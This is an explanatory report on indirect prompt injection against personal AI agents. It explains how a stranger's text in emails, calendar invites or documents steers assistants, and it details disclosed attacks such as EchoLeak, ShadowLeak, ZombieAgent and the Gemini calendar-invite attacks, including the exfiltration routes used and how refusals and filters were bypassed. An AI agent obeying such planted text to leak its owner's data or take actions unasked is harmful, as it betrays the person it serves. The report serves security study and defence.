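# Untrusted inbound content and high-privilege actions in personal AI agents

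## How can a stranger's email make an AI assistant act?

A personal agent is an AI assistant that can read a person's accounts and files and act in them on that person's behalf. It might sort a mailbox, answer a meeting request or update a spreadsheet. These tasks require it to read inbound content, which is anything that someone other than its owner may have written, such as emails, calendar invites, web pages and shared documents. It can also take high-privilege actions, which cause harm if misused, including sending data out, changing records, spending money or running code. This combination creates a security problem because a stranger with no access to the owner's account can still get text to an agent that has access.

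### The agent loop

At the centre of an agent is a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and generates more text. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, offers a one-line description that many engineers now share: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop for OpenAI's coding agent, and an email assistant of this kind works in the same way:

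1. The owner makes a request. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a single text, the prompt.
2. The harness passes the prompt to the model as tokens, which are numbers standing for pieces of text, and the model generates new tokens in response.
3. The output is either an answer for the owner or a tool call, a structured request that makes other software do something, such as fetch the newest emails.
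4. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The model runs again on the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until it produces an answer.

One request can take hundreds of these rounds. Whatever the agent fetches in an early round normally stays in the prompt for later ones, so an email it read at the start can still affect a tool call much later. When the agent sends or deletes something, the model only writes the tool call, and ordinary software executes it with the owner's permissions.

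### Why the owner's words and a stranger's words arrive together

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, represents an agent's context C at each step as four parts: the developers' rules, the owner's request, the agent's own earlier messages and actions, and everything that came from outside. A function Γ flattens C into one sequence of tokens, x = Γ(C), in which the four parts become stretches of a single text. The model computes its next output from x alone.

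Developers try to preserve the distinction with role tags, which mark a passage as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some roles more weight than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how well these tags work. The researchers trained small classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag disagreed. In a conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct. The probability was still 85 percent when the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as user text, which shows that style outweighed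 the tag.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles, and 70 percent where they measured the most. The classifiers need access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes from open-weight models and may not fully apply to the closed models behind most commercial assistants.

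Researchers can also measure the separation between instructions and data from a model's behavior. *ASIDE* (2025) uses a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part, and a model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part but ignores it in the data part. According to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the test's developers found that current models do not keep a usable separation and that neither prompting nor further training reliably produces one.

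### Indirect prompt injection

Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could abandon a translation task and obey a command in the text it was meant to translate. A day later, in September 2022, Willison (2022) proposed calling this "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In these first examples, the attacker typed the text directly into the system.

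In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) describe an attack they call indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in inbound content and the model follows them as if the user had given them. It differs from jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model out of its own restrictions, because here the user is the victim and has asked for something harmless.

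Greshake and colleagues made the first systematic study of planted text. They classified the routes by which it arrives (a page the assistant retrieves, an email someone sends to it, a passage the user unwittingly pastes in) and the harms that can follow, from data theft and fraud to wrong summaries. They also built a mock assistant that could search, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. In their demonstrations, planted text made the assistant send the same text to the owner's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it. Planted text that the assistant had saved in its notes took effect again in a later session. On Bing Chat, Microsoft's live search assistant, the chat filter stopped certain instructions when a user typed them but not when they arrived in a web page. The demonstrations used models from early 2023 and did not include success rates. The classification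 has lasted, and it already included email assistants that can both read and send.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described this kind of failure in 1988, long before language models. Its example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form a machine could run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Any user could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

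Every component had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the company and the user but no way to specify which it was using for a given request. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with one supplied by the user. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to supply.

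A personal agent is a deputy in the same position, acting with its owner's authority while reading text from people who have none. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the agent's case is harder than the compiler's, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer could repair the compiler because separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so each could carry its own authority. In a language model, any token in the prompt can influence any tool call, and nothing in the call records which sentence prompted it. David C concludes that designers should assume an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and limit the tools accordingly.

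### Sources and sinks

Security engineers examine such a system for sources, where untrusted content enters, and sinks, where actions take effect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this older method to agents and notes that an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Lecture slides from UT Austin use the same pairing for coding agents, with emails, web pages and proposed code changes as sources and the command shell, files, network and cloud services as sinks.

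The LivePI benchmark shows that even a modest set-up can be attacked in many ways. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an agent that can browse, message, handle files and execute code, on a real virtual machine with test accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They tried to make it do five things: send out protected information, send out a summary of the inbox, change security settings, fetch or run unsafe code, and transfer cryptocurrency.

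| Source | How a stranger's text reaches the agent | Sinks tested | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The agent retrieves a message from the mailbox | All five | 50 |
| Group chat (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack) | An unverified participant mentions the agent in a message | All five | 15 |
| Document on disk | The agent opens the file during an ordinary request | All five | 50 |
| Web page | The agent fetches a public post as reference material | All five | 50 |
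| Code repository | The agent downloads or installs a package during set-up | Four of the five | 4 |

Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the planted content changed what the agent did and the attacker's goal was achieved. By that standard, between 10.7 and 29.6 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models drove the agent. The models included GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Success also varied widely between channels, and group-chat attacks succeeded with every model. This may be partly because the software can pass a group-chat message to the model in a role meant for instructions, in which case even a model that followed its role tags perfectly would give a stranger's message too much weight.

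### From inbox to outbox

Suppose an owner asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email. The model calls a tool to fetch the new messages, and the harness appends them to the prompt. One message is from a stranger and contains text effectively addressed to the assistant. That message is the source. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because the agent has to read the mailbox to summarize it.

In the next round, the model's prompt contains both the owner's request and the stranger's text. If the model follows the stranger's text, it outputs a new tool call, perhaps to search the owner's files for a particular document. The harness runs the search and appends the result. In another round, the model calls the mail tool, which is the sink, to send the document to an outside address. The mail service accepts the message because it comes from the owner's account through software the owner has authorized.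 The model then writes the summary, and the owner may see nothing unusual in it.

Security researchers call such an attack zero-click because the owner did nothing beyond using the assistant normally. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was of this kind. A defender could break the chain by having the model disregard the planted text, having the harness refuse a call to the mail tool during a task that only requires reading, or having the agent ask the owner before it sends anything. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns users against broad instructions to review their email and take whatever action is needed, because these make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. Such broad requests also make it much harder for the harness to identify which tool calls the task does not need.

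### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that meets all three can leak its owner's data. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, no stranger can reach it, or it cannot send the data out.

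An agent can meet the third condition, the ability to exfiltrate private data (move it to a place the attacker can read), even without an email tool. Willison points out that loading an image from a web address can send information to whoever runs that address, and so can a link that the user clicks. Owners can also assemble the trifecta without noticing, by connecting tools from different suppliers that are each harmless alone. Sometimes a single tool is enough, as in Willison's example of a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could read public comments that anyone may post, read the owner's private code, and publish changes where others could see them.

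The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes records, weakens a security setting or pays the wrong person does harm even if no private data leaves the account. Three of the five LivePI sinks involve this kind of harm. The Agents Rule of Two, a later guideline from Meta, widens the trifecta's third condition to cover such actions.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

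SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program builds a query by joining its own command to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types fragments of SQL can alter the command. Parameterized queries prevent this. The program first sends the database a query with a blank in it, the database fixes the query's structure, and the program then fills the blank with the visitor's text. The database can now treat that text only as a value, however cleverly it is phrased, so nobody has to recognize it as malicious.

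In 2022, Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. Readers soon pointed out that a version of GPT-3 already accepted two such inputs, and that instructions planted in the data still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. Narisetty and colleagues explain that SQL has a formal grammar, which lets a parser separate commands from values before anything runs, while English has no grammar that would allow this. Whether a sentence in an email is an order, a quotation or a piece of news depends on its meaning and context, which the model under attack has to interpret.

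David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The argument shows that the methods that protect a database cannot guarantee that a model will resist injection. It does not show that every attack works. Narisetty and colleagues note that some model-level defenses keep the success rates of simple attacks low, though experiments are needed to find out how low those rates can go.

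Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering (manipulating people with plausible stories) more than blunt commands. For example, an email that gives a false account number for a real invoice contains no instruction. Detecting the attack requires recognizing that the number is false, often without the context that would show this. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service employee. Some callers will deceive the employee, so the employer caps the refunds that any one employee can issue.

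### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can and cannot do, and claims about a defense mean little without one. Researchers who study agents have largely settled on a model in which the owner is honest and asks for something legitimate, while the attacker writes content that the agent will read. *CounterSteer* (2026) limits the attacker to text that arrives through tool results and rules out any control over the developers' instructions, the owner's messages, the tool definitions or the machines that run the model. *AgentSecBench* (2026) likewise excludes tampering with the model's weights or training data. The attacker also doesn't have the password to the owner's account, and the attack in the inbox example doesn't require it.

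An attacker who controls only a small piece of text can still influence an agent. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that make unprompted recommendations, and let a seller control only the text attached to its own product. The seller knew nothing about the user, but its generic instructions led the agent, running on GPT-5, to use the user's private preferences to argue for that product. In three test environments, the share of users who approved the purchase or choice rose by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. Other language models played the users, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real people would agree. The results do show one way harm can occur even when the agent stays within its permissions and the owner gives the final approval.

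*CounterSteer* separates two degrees of compromise. In a tool hijack, the agent makes a call the attacker chose. In parameter manipulation, the agent makes the call the owner wanted, but with a detail the attacker chose, such as the recipient of a document. A safeguard that checks only which tools an agent uses would catch many hijacks but miss the altered recipient.

The common threat model's assumption that whatever the owner types is trustworthy fails when the owner pastes in text from elsewhere. Assumptions about what the attacker knows also matter. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who understands the whole system, including its defenses, and can keep adjusting the planted text until something works. Many published tests instead use static attacks, designed before the defense existed. A low success rate for static attacks is weaker evidence that a defense works than the same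 rate for adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who has studied the defense.

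## How have emails and documents made assistants leak private data?

Since 2025, security researchers have published several attacks in which planted text made a widely used assistant collect private data and send it to an outsider. All were demonstrations, and the vendors fixed the flaws before the details became public. The researchers spent much of their effort finding a way to get the data out.

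### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other workplace programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Copilot, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted the product by mid-2024. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, and copies whatever looks relevant into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email an employee, so an outsider's text can end up in the prompt.

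Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months analyzing Copilot to see whether an outsider could exploit it. They found that a single email was enough, named the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The flaw is listed publicly as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

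*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account. An email can influence Copilot only if the search retrieves it, and an email about one subject would normally be retrieved only for questions about that subject. The researchers found that one long email could match questions on many workplace subjects, so an attacker didn't have to guess what the employee would ask. The email then had to get past four safeguards.

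Microsoft used a classifier to detect planted instructions in incoming text and block them before they reached the model. The researchers' email was worded as a request to the employee who received it, as much ordinary business email is, and the classifier let it through. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training such a classifier, and considers this kind of email inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

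Copilot could not send email on its own, so an attacker had to get the data out inside a web address, which whoever runs the site can read. To prevent this, Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a markup language with several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them. At this stage, the employee would still have had to click the link for the data to leak.

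The filter had the same gap for images as for links, so an answer could include an image whose address contained the employee's data. Browsers load images automatically, so the attack no longer required the employee to click anything (a "zero-click" attack).

Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load material, and this should still have stopped the browser from loading the image. Most of the listed sites belonged to Microsoft, and one of them was a Teams service that fetches outside web content on a user's behalf. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. The researchers had first found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but unlike the Teams relay, it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation.

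Copilot usually lists the documents it used for an answer, which might have alerted the employee, but the planted text also suppressed that reference. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Ravia calls the underlying failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that borrows those of a more powerful one, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem. The safeguards checked the wording of an email, the notation of a link and the domain of an image, but none tracked that an outsider's email was causing an internal document to leave the company.

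### Five months to a fix

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Gruss said the process took five months in total, which he called "on the (very) high side", and that Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them. Reddy and Gujral date the final repair to May. Microsoft made it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before then. Microsoft's advisory and Aim's research appeared on June 11, 2025.

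Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers, and SC Media reported the company's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence for this, because customers would have noticed little of the attack. Microsoft could check better than its customers because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, so the reliability of its assurance depends on how well it searched its records.

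Aim presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on an AI agent. Willison described it as an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products, in which planted text makes the assistant put private data into a link that the victim then clicks. EchoLeak needed no click, and it worked in a major product that already had several defenses against this attack.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim in September 2025, and Aim's researchers became Cato AI Labs. On December 3, 2026, they published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

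All three attacks begin like EchoLeak. An email arrives, the employee never opens it, and Copilot retrieves it while answering an ordinary work question. Microsoft's protections against injection blocked none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The attacks differ in how they get the data out.

| Way out | What sent the data | Catalogue number | Fixed in 2026 |
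|---|---|---|---|
| Address of an image in Copilot's answer | Microsoft's Bing service, after the browser loaded the image | CVE-2026-124115 | November 15 |
| Link inside a document that Copilot saved | Microsoft's servers, while processing the document | CVE-2026-124132 | November 11 |
| Code that Copilot ran | The code itself, from inside a sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | September 17 |

The image attack closely resembles EchoLeak but uses Bing instead of Teams. Bing was already on the list of trusted sites that Ravia published in June 2025. In June 2026, another company's researchers disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that also used Bing as the relay but required a click. A similar route stayed open until November, despite any changes Microsoft made after SearchLeak.

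The saved-document attack relied on Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and store them in the employee's account, where Microsoft's servers process them in the background. In the researchers' tests, those servers passed on the confidential data between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news account. Nobody had to open the document, and the employee's browser was not involved, so a policy on what the browser may load could not have stopped the transfer.

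In the remaining attack, the researchers broke out of a sandbox, a sealed environment where Copilot runs Python code. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that this block failed. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected them.

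Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. The sandbox repair came four to seven weeks after Cato's report, and the Bing repair twelve to sixteen weeks after. Cato knows of no real attacks or affected customers.

According to Antipov, other AI agents helped the researchers by writing test cases, analyzing Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempts, with people directing the work. Attackers could automate their search in the same way, so defenders can't count on a gap staying hidden just because it is tedious to find.

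### What Microsoft had fixed, and what recurred

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in saying this, but readers can compare the two sets of attacks directly.

Reddy and Gujral say that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. It also reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. However, an assistant that ignores outside email is less useful to someone whose job is answering it.

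In 2026, an outsider's email still reached the same prompt as internal documents, the injection defenses still let it through, and a trusted Microsoft service still relayed data to an address the attacker chose. Copilot had also gained new abilities, and two of them, saving files and running code, gave attackers ways to extract data that EchoLeak had not used. So Cato's verdict seems fair as a judgment on the root of the problem. The three successful attacks show that the defenses can fail but not how often, so the verdict is harder to assess as a judgment on the defenses overall.

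Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating outside content from internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest, for example, wrapping outside text in special markers and instructing the model never to obey anything between them. Markers alone may not be enough, because style mattered more than labels in role-tag experiments by Ye and colleagues. Gruss told Goldman that a fix would need either controls added case by case or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. As far as public accounts show, Microsoft's fixes for ReLeak blocked specific routes by which data could leak.

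### ShadowLeak: a leak from the vendor's own servers

In EchoLeak, the victim's browser made the first request that carried data out. *ShadowLeak*, by Radware, another network security company, describes an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT that did not involve the browser. Radware tested Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail as well as to the web.

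In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. The mailbox held a real message from the personnel department with the employee's name and address. It also held an email from the attacker, containing instructions that could be invisible to a human reader. The agent read both emails, then used its browsing tool to send the name and address to a server the researchers controlled, without asking the user or displaying anything.

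At first, the agent refused straightforward requests and treated the researchers' web address as suspicious, searching for information about it instead of opening it. The researchers revised the email over several rounds, helped by seeing parts of the model's reasoning, which showed them what was stopping it. They report that it was fairly easy to persuade the model that the task was legitimate, but much harder to get it to carry out a suspicious action.

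Radware's attack eventually succeeded because of two weaknesses. The restrictions did not apply consistently, so a request that failed once might succeed on another attempt. Also, the part of the system that made the web request did not recognize the personal data in the form the model sent it. The final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, although Radware doesn't say how many it ran. The early refusals show that the model's training had some effect, but a tester who stopped after the first two failed attempts would have concluded that the agent was safe.

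A company's network monitoring would not have detected the request because it came from OpenAI's computers. The attacker could also choose from more destinations for the data than in EchoLeak. ChatGPT restricts which sites it will display images from, but Radware observed no similar limit on the addresses the agent could open.

Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged the report on September 3. The findings became public on September 18, the same day as Paganini's report, *ShadowLeak* (2025).

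### ZombieAgent: a way around the repair

After ShadowLeak, in which ChatGPT leaked data by adding it to a web address, OpenAI stopped the assistant from changing links before opening them. Eight days after ShadowLeak became public, Radware reported that it had bypassed this rule too.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains the gap. The rule limited what the agent could write into an address, but the agent could still choose among addresses the attacker had prepared, and anyone who saw the sequence of choices could read a message from it. The researchers again reported success in every test. Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a summary of a news report, says that OpenAI then barred the agent from opening links that come from emails, with exceptions such as links listed in a well-known public index. This second fix deals with the problem more directly than a limit on editing,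 because it restricts who can supply the address.

Radware also found a way to make the attack last. ChatGPT's memory carries information about the user from one conversation to the next. To prevent emails from writing to this memory, OpenAI did not allow the assistant to use it after using a connected account in the same chat. But the assistant could still use memory first and the connected account afterwards, and a file that the user shared could change the memory. Once the user had shared such a file, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each new message, even in a new chat. The researchers also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

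A further variant of Radware's attack collected addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send them the same email. The attack could therefore spread without access to the victim's mail-sending tool. Greshake and colleagues had already made a mock assistant spread planted text to its owner's contacts in 2023.

Radware submitted its first report on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16, nearly twelve weeks later. Radware (2026) announced the findings on January 8.

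### GeminiJack

A similar flaw affected Google's Gemini Enterprise, a set of assistant tools for companies, and Vertex AI Search, a platform for building search tools. Researchers at Noma Security found the flaw in June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public, and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

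An attacker could exploit GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, by planting instructions in an email, a calendar invite or a shared document. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that the instructions took effect when an employee ran a routine search, and could have exposed emails, calendars and documents. Noma published its findings in December 2025, after Google had fixed the flaw. Other attacks on Gemini used calendar invites to trigger actions rather than leaks.

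Noma called GeminiJack "an architectural weakness" rather than an ordinary bug, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. The leaks at Microsoft, OpenAI and Google support that reading. The three companies built their products separately, but in each one a stranger's text and the owner's private data reached the same model during an ordinary request.

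### Attacks that begin with a click

Researchers at Varonis, a data security company, found three other attacks on Copilot in which the instruction came in a link that the victim clicked. Reprompt worked against the personal version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, five months after the report, according to The Next Web. The link contained only the first instruction, and the attacker's server supplied the rest, so nobody could tell from the link what data the attacker wanted. The Cloud Security Alliance stresses that Reprompt, unlike EchoLeak, did not require the user to type a prompt or connect any accounts. SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), disclosed in June 2026, worked against the business version. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) explains that Copilot treated the search terms in a link as instructions. A safeguard made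 the finished answer harmless, but the browser could load an image while the answer was still appearing, and Bing relayed the data. CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), which TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered in August 2026, combined malicious links with false entries in the assistant's memory. Users could in principle avoid these three attacks, unlike EchoLeak, by not clicking the link. But the SearchLeak link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so a careful user had little reason to distrust it and a filter for fraudulent links had little reason to block it.

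The click also affects how severe experts consider these flaws. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10, and flaws that require the victim to do something score lower on it. Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5, or medium, because of the click. The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high, after judging that no user interaction was needed, and Varonis called it critical. ReLeak's sandbox flaw has a score of 8.6, and Microsoft rates it critical. Antipov reports that the original score was 7.4. The other two ReLeak flaws had no confirmed public scores in early December 2026.

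### Exits that did not look like exits

In early 2025, Copilot met all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The third would have been easy to miss, because Copilot could not send an email and could only write an answer on an employee's screen. The data left only because three features, each with an ordinary purpose, worked together: the answer could contain an image, the browser loaded images, and a Teams service fetched outside content for the browser.

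The same is true of the background processing of saved documents and, in ZombieAgent, of the assistant's freedom to choose which link to open. Vendors had built these features to display, store or look up information, and had not treated them as ways to send data out. The ReLeak sandbox is a partial exception, because Microsoft had recognized that code could send data out and had tried, unsuccessfully, to block it.

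Where data leaves from also determines who can monitor it. A company can monitor its employees' browsers, which made the first requests in EchoLeak and the ReLeak image attack. It can't monitor OpenAI's servers, where ShadowLeak took place. Nor would an employee watching the conversation have seen Microsoft's servers process a saved file minutes after the conversation ended. Customers depend on the vendor to notice leaks from the vendor's own servers.

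Limiting outgoing traffic to a list of trusted sites provides little protection if one of those sites will forward requests to any other site. After SearchLeak, Varonis advised security teams to review which of their trusted sites can fetch other addresses on request.

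## How have calendar invites and web pages led to unwanted actions and code execution?

The attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini Enterprise mostly leaked private data. Planted text can also make an assistant change things in its owner's calendar, home or computer. The most serious outcome is remote code execution, in which an outsider runs a program of their choice on someone else's computer. Researchers have shown all of these effects, often starting with a calendar invite, because an invite can appear in a person's calendar before they accept it.

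### An invitation to Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on three of Google's consumer assistants: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. The attacker planted text in the title of a calendar invite, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document. The text had no effect until the victim asked the assistant an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that week. To answer, the assistant fetched the event and read its title.

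Google Calendar lets users choose whether invites appear automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has replied. Nassi and colleagues expected most people to keep the default. They also noted that some plausible attackers, such as a jealous spouse or a former friend, are already known senders.

The researchers describe 14 scenarios in five classes, and rated the risk of each.

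| Class | What the planted text does | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes the assistant's answers in one conversation | Abusive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Changes saved information that later conversations use | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Misuses the same service that fetched the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
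| Automatic agent invocation | Sets off a different service inside the assistant | Opening windows (critical), starting a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video (critical), sending out meeting titles (very high), sending out email (critical), spreading a worm (critical) |

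In one demonstration, the user asked about upcoming events and then thanked the assistant, which responded by opening an apartment's internet-connected windows. In another, the phone launched Zoom and streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. To steal data, the attack made the phone's browser open a web address containing the titles of six of the user's meetings. Any such visit also gave the attacker's site the phone's network address, which reveals its rough location.

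The evidence is weaker for two of the scenarios. Nassi and colleagues relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration for the disinformation scenario, and they only argue that an attacker could extend the email theft into a worm that spreads from one user's contacts to the next. They ran all their experiments on their own accounts and did not publish success rates.

### From the calendar to the windows

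Google had tried to prevent this kind of escalation. A Gemini assistant consists of a central model, the orchestrator, and specialized agents for services such as Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. Only the orchestrator can start another agent, and each agent's context is private, so a calendar agent that has read something malicious can't switch on a boiler.

The calendar agent has to report what it finds, and its report included the event's title, which a stranger had written. The stranger's text thus reached the orchestrator, which could start any agent. The text also postponed the action until the user's next message, so the action seemed to follow from something the user had typed.

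*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this delay can defeat a design in which an assistant fixes its plan before it reads any outside content. The plan for the current request stays intact, but the planted text is still in the conversation when the assistant plans its response to the next one. A safeguard that resets with each new user message will miss the attack, so safeguards have to track outside text for as long as it remains in the prompt.

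### What the risk ratings measure

Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored the impact of each attack from negligible to critical in four areas (money, daily operations, safety and privacy) and used the worst of the four. For likelihood, they averaged six scores between 0 and 3, where a higher score means an easier attack:

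L = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

Most of the attacks need only a laptop (3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine question from the user (2). These likelihood scores average 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A table combines likelihood and impact into one rating. Opening the windows was rated critical because it exposes the user's private life and could let a burglar in, while starting the boiler was rated high.

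The paper's headline result is that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its list puts ten of the fourteen, or 71 percent, in that range. The difference may come from counting the Zoom attack twice, since the researchers carried it out by both invite and email. Either percentage depends on which scenarios they chose to list. The "very likely" score measures how little an attacker needs to mount the attack, and does not estimate how often attackers try it or succeed.

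The researchers repeated the exercise assuming Google had adopted five safeguards, including isolation between agents and a check on whether outside content had changed what the assistant was about to do. Likelihood fell to about 1.2, or "unlikely", and no threat rated above medium. They did not test this result, which rests on their judgment that an attacker would now need doctoral-level expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and months of work.

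### Google's fixes and Miggo's invite

The team reported its findings to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. According to Nassi and colleagues, the layered defenses Google has described publicly either did not work or were not yet in place during the study. Google then required users to confirm more of the sensitive operations, including those involving a user's documents, several apps at once or devices in the home. It also improved detection of suspicious links and added classifiers to filter out planted instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations, reported that the defenses held, and deployed the defenses before the findings became public in August. In its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had given it videos of them working on its products.

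Bruce Schneier, a security writer and co-author of *The Promptware Kill Chain*, doubted that such fixes could be complete. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), he wrote that there are infinitely many prompt injection attacks "with no way to block them as a class".

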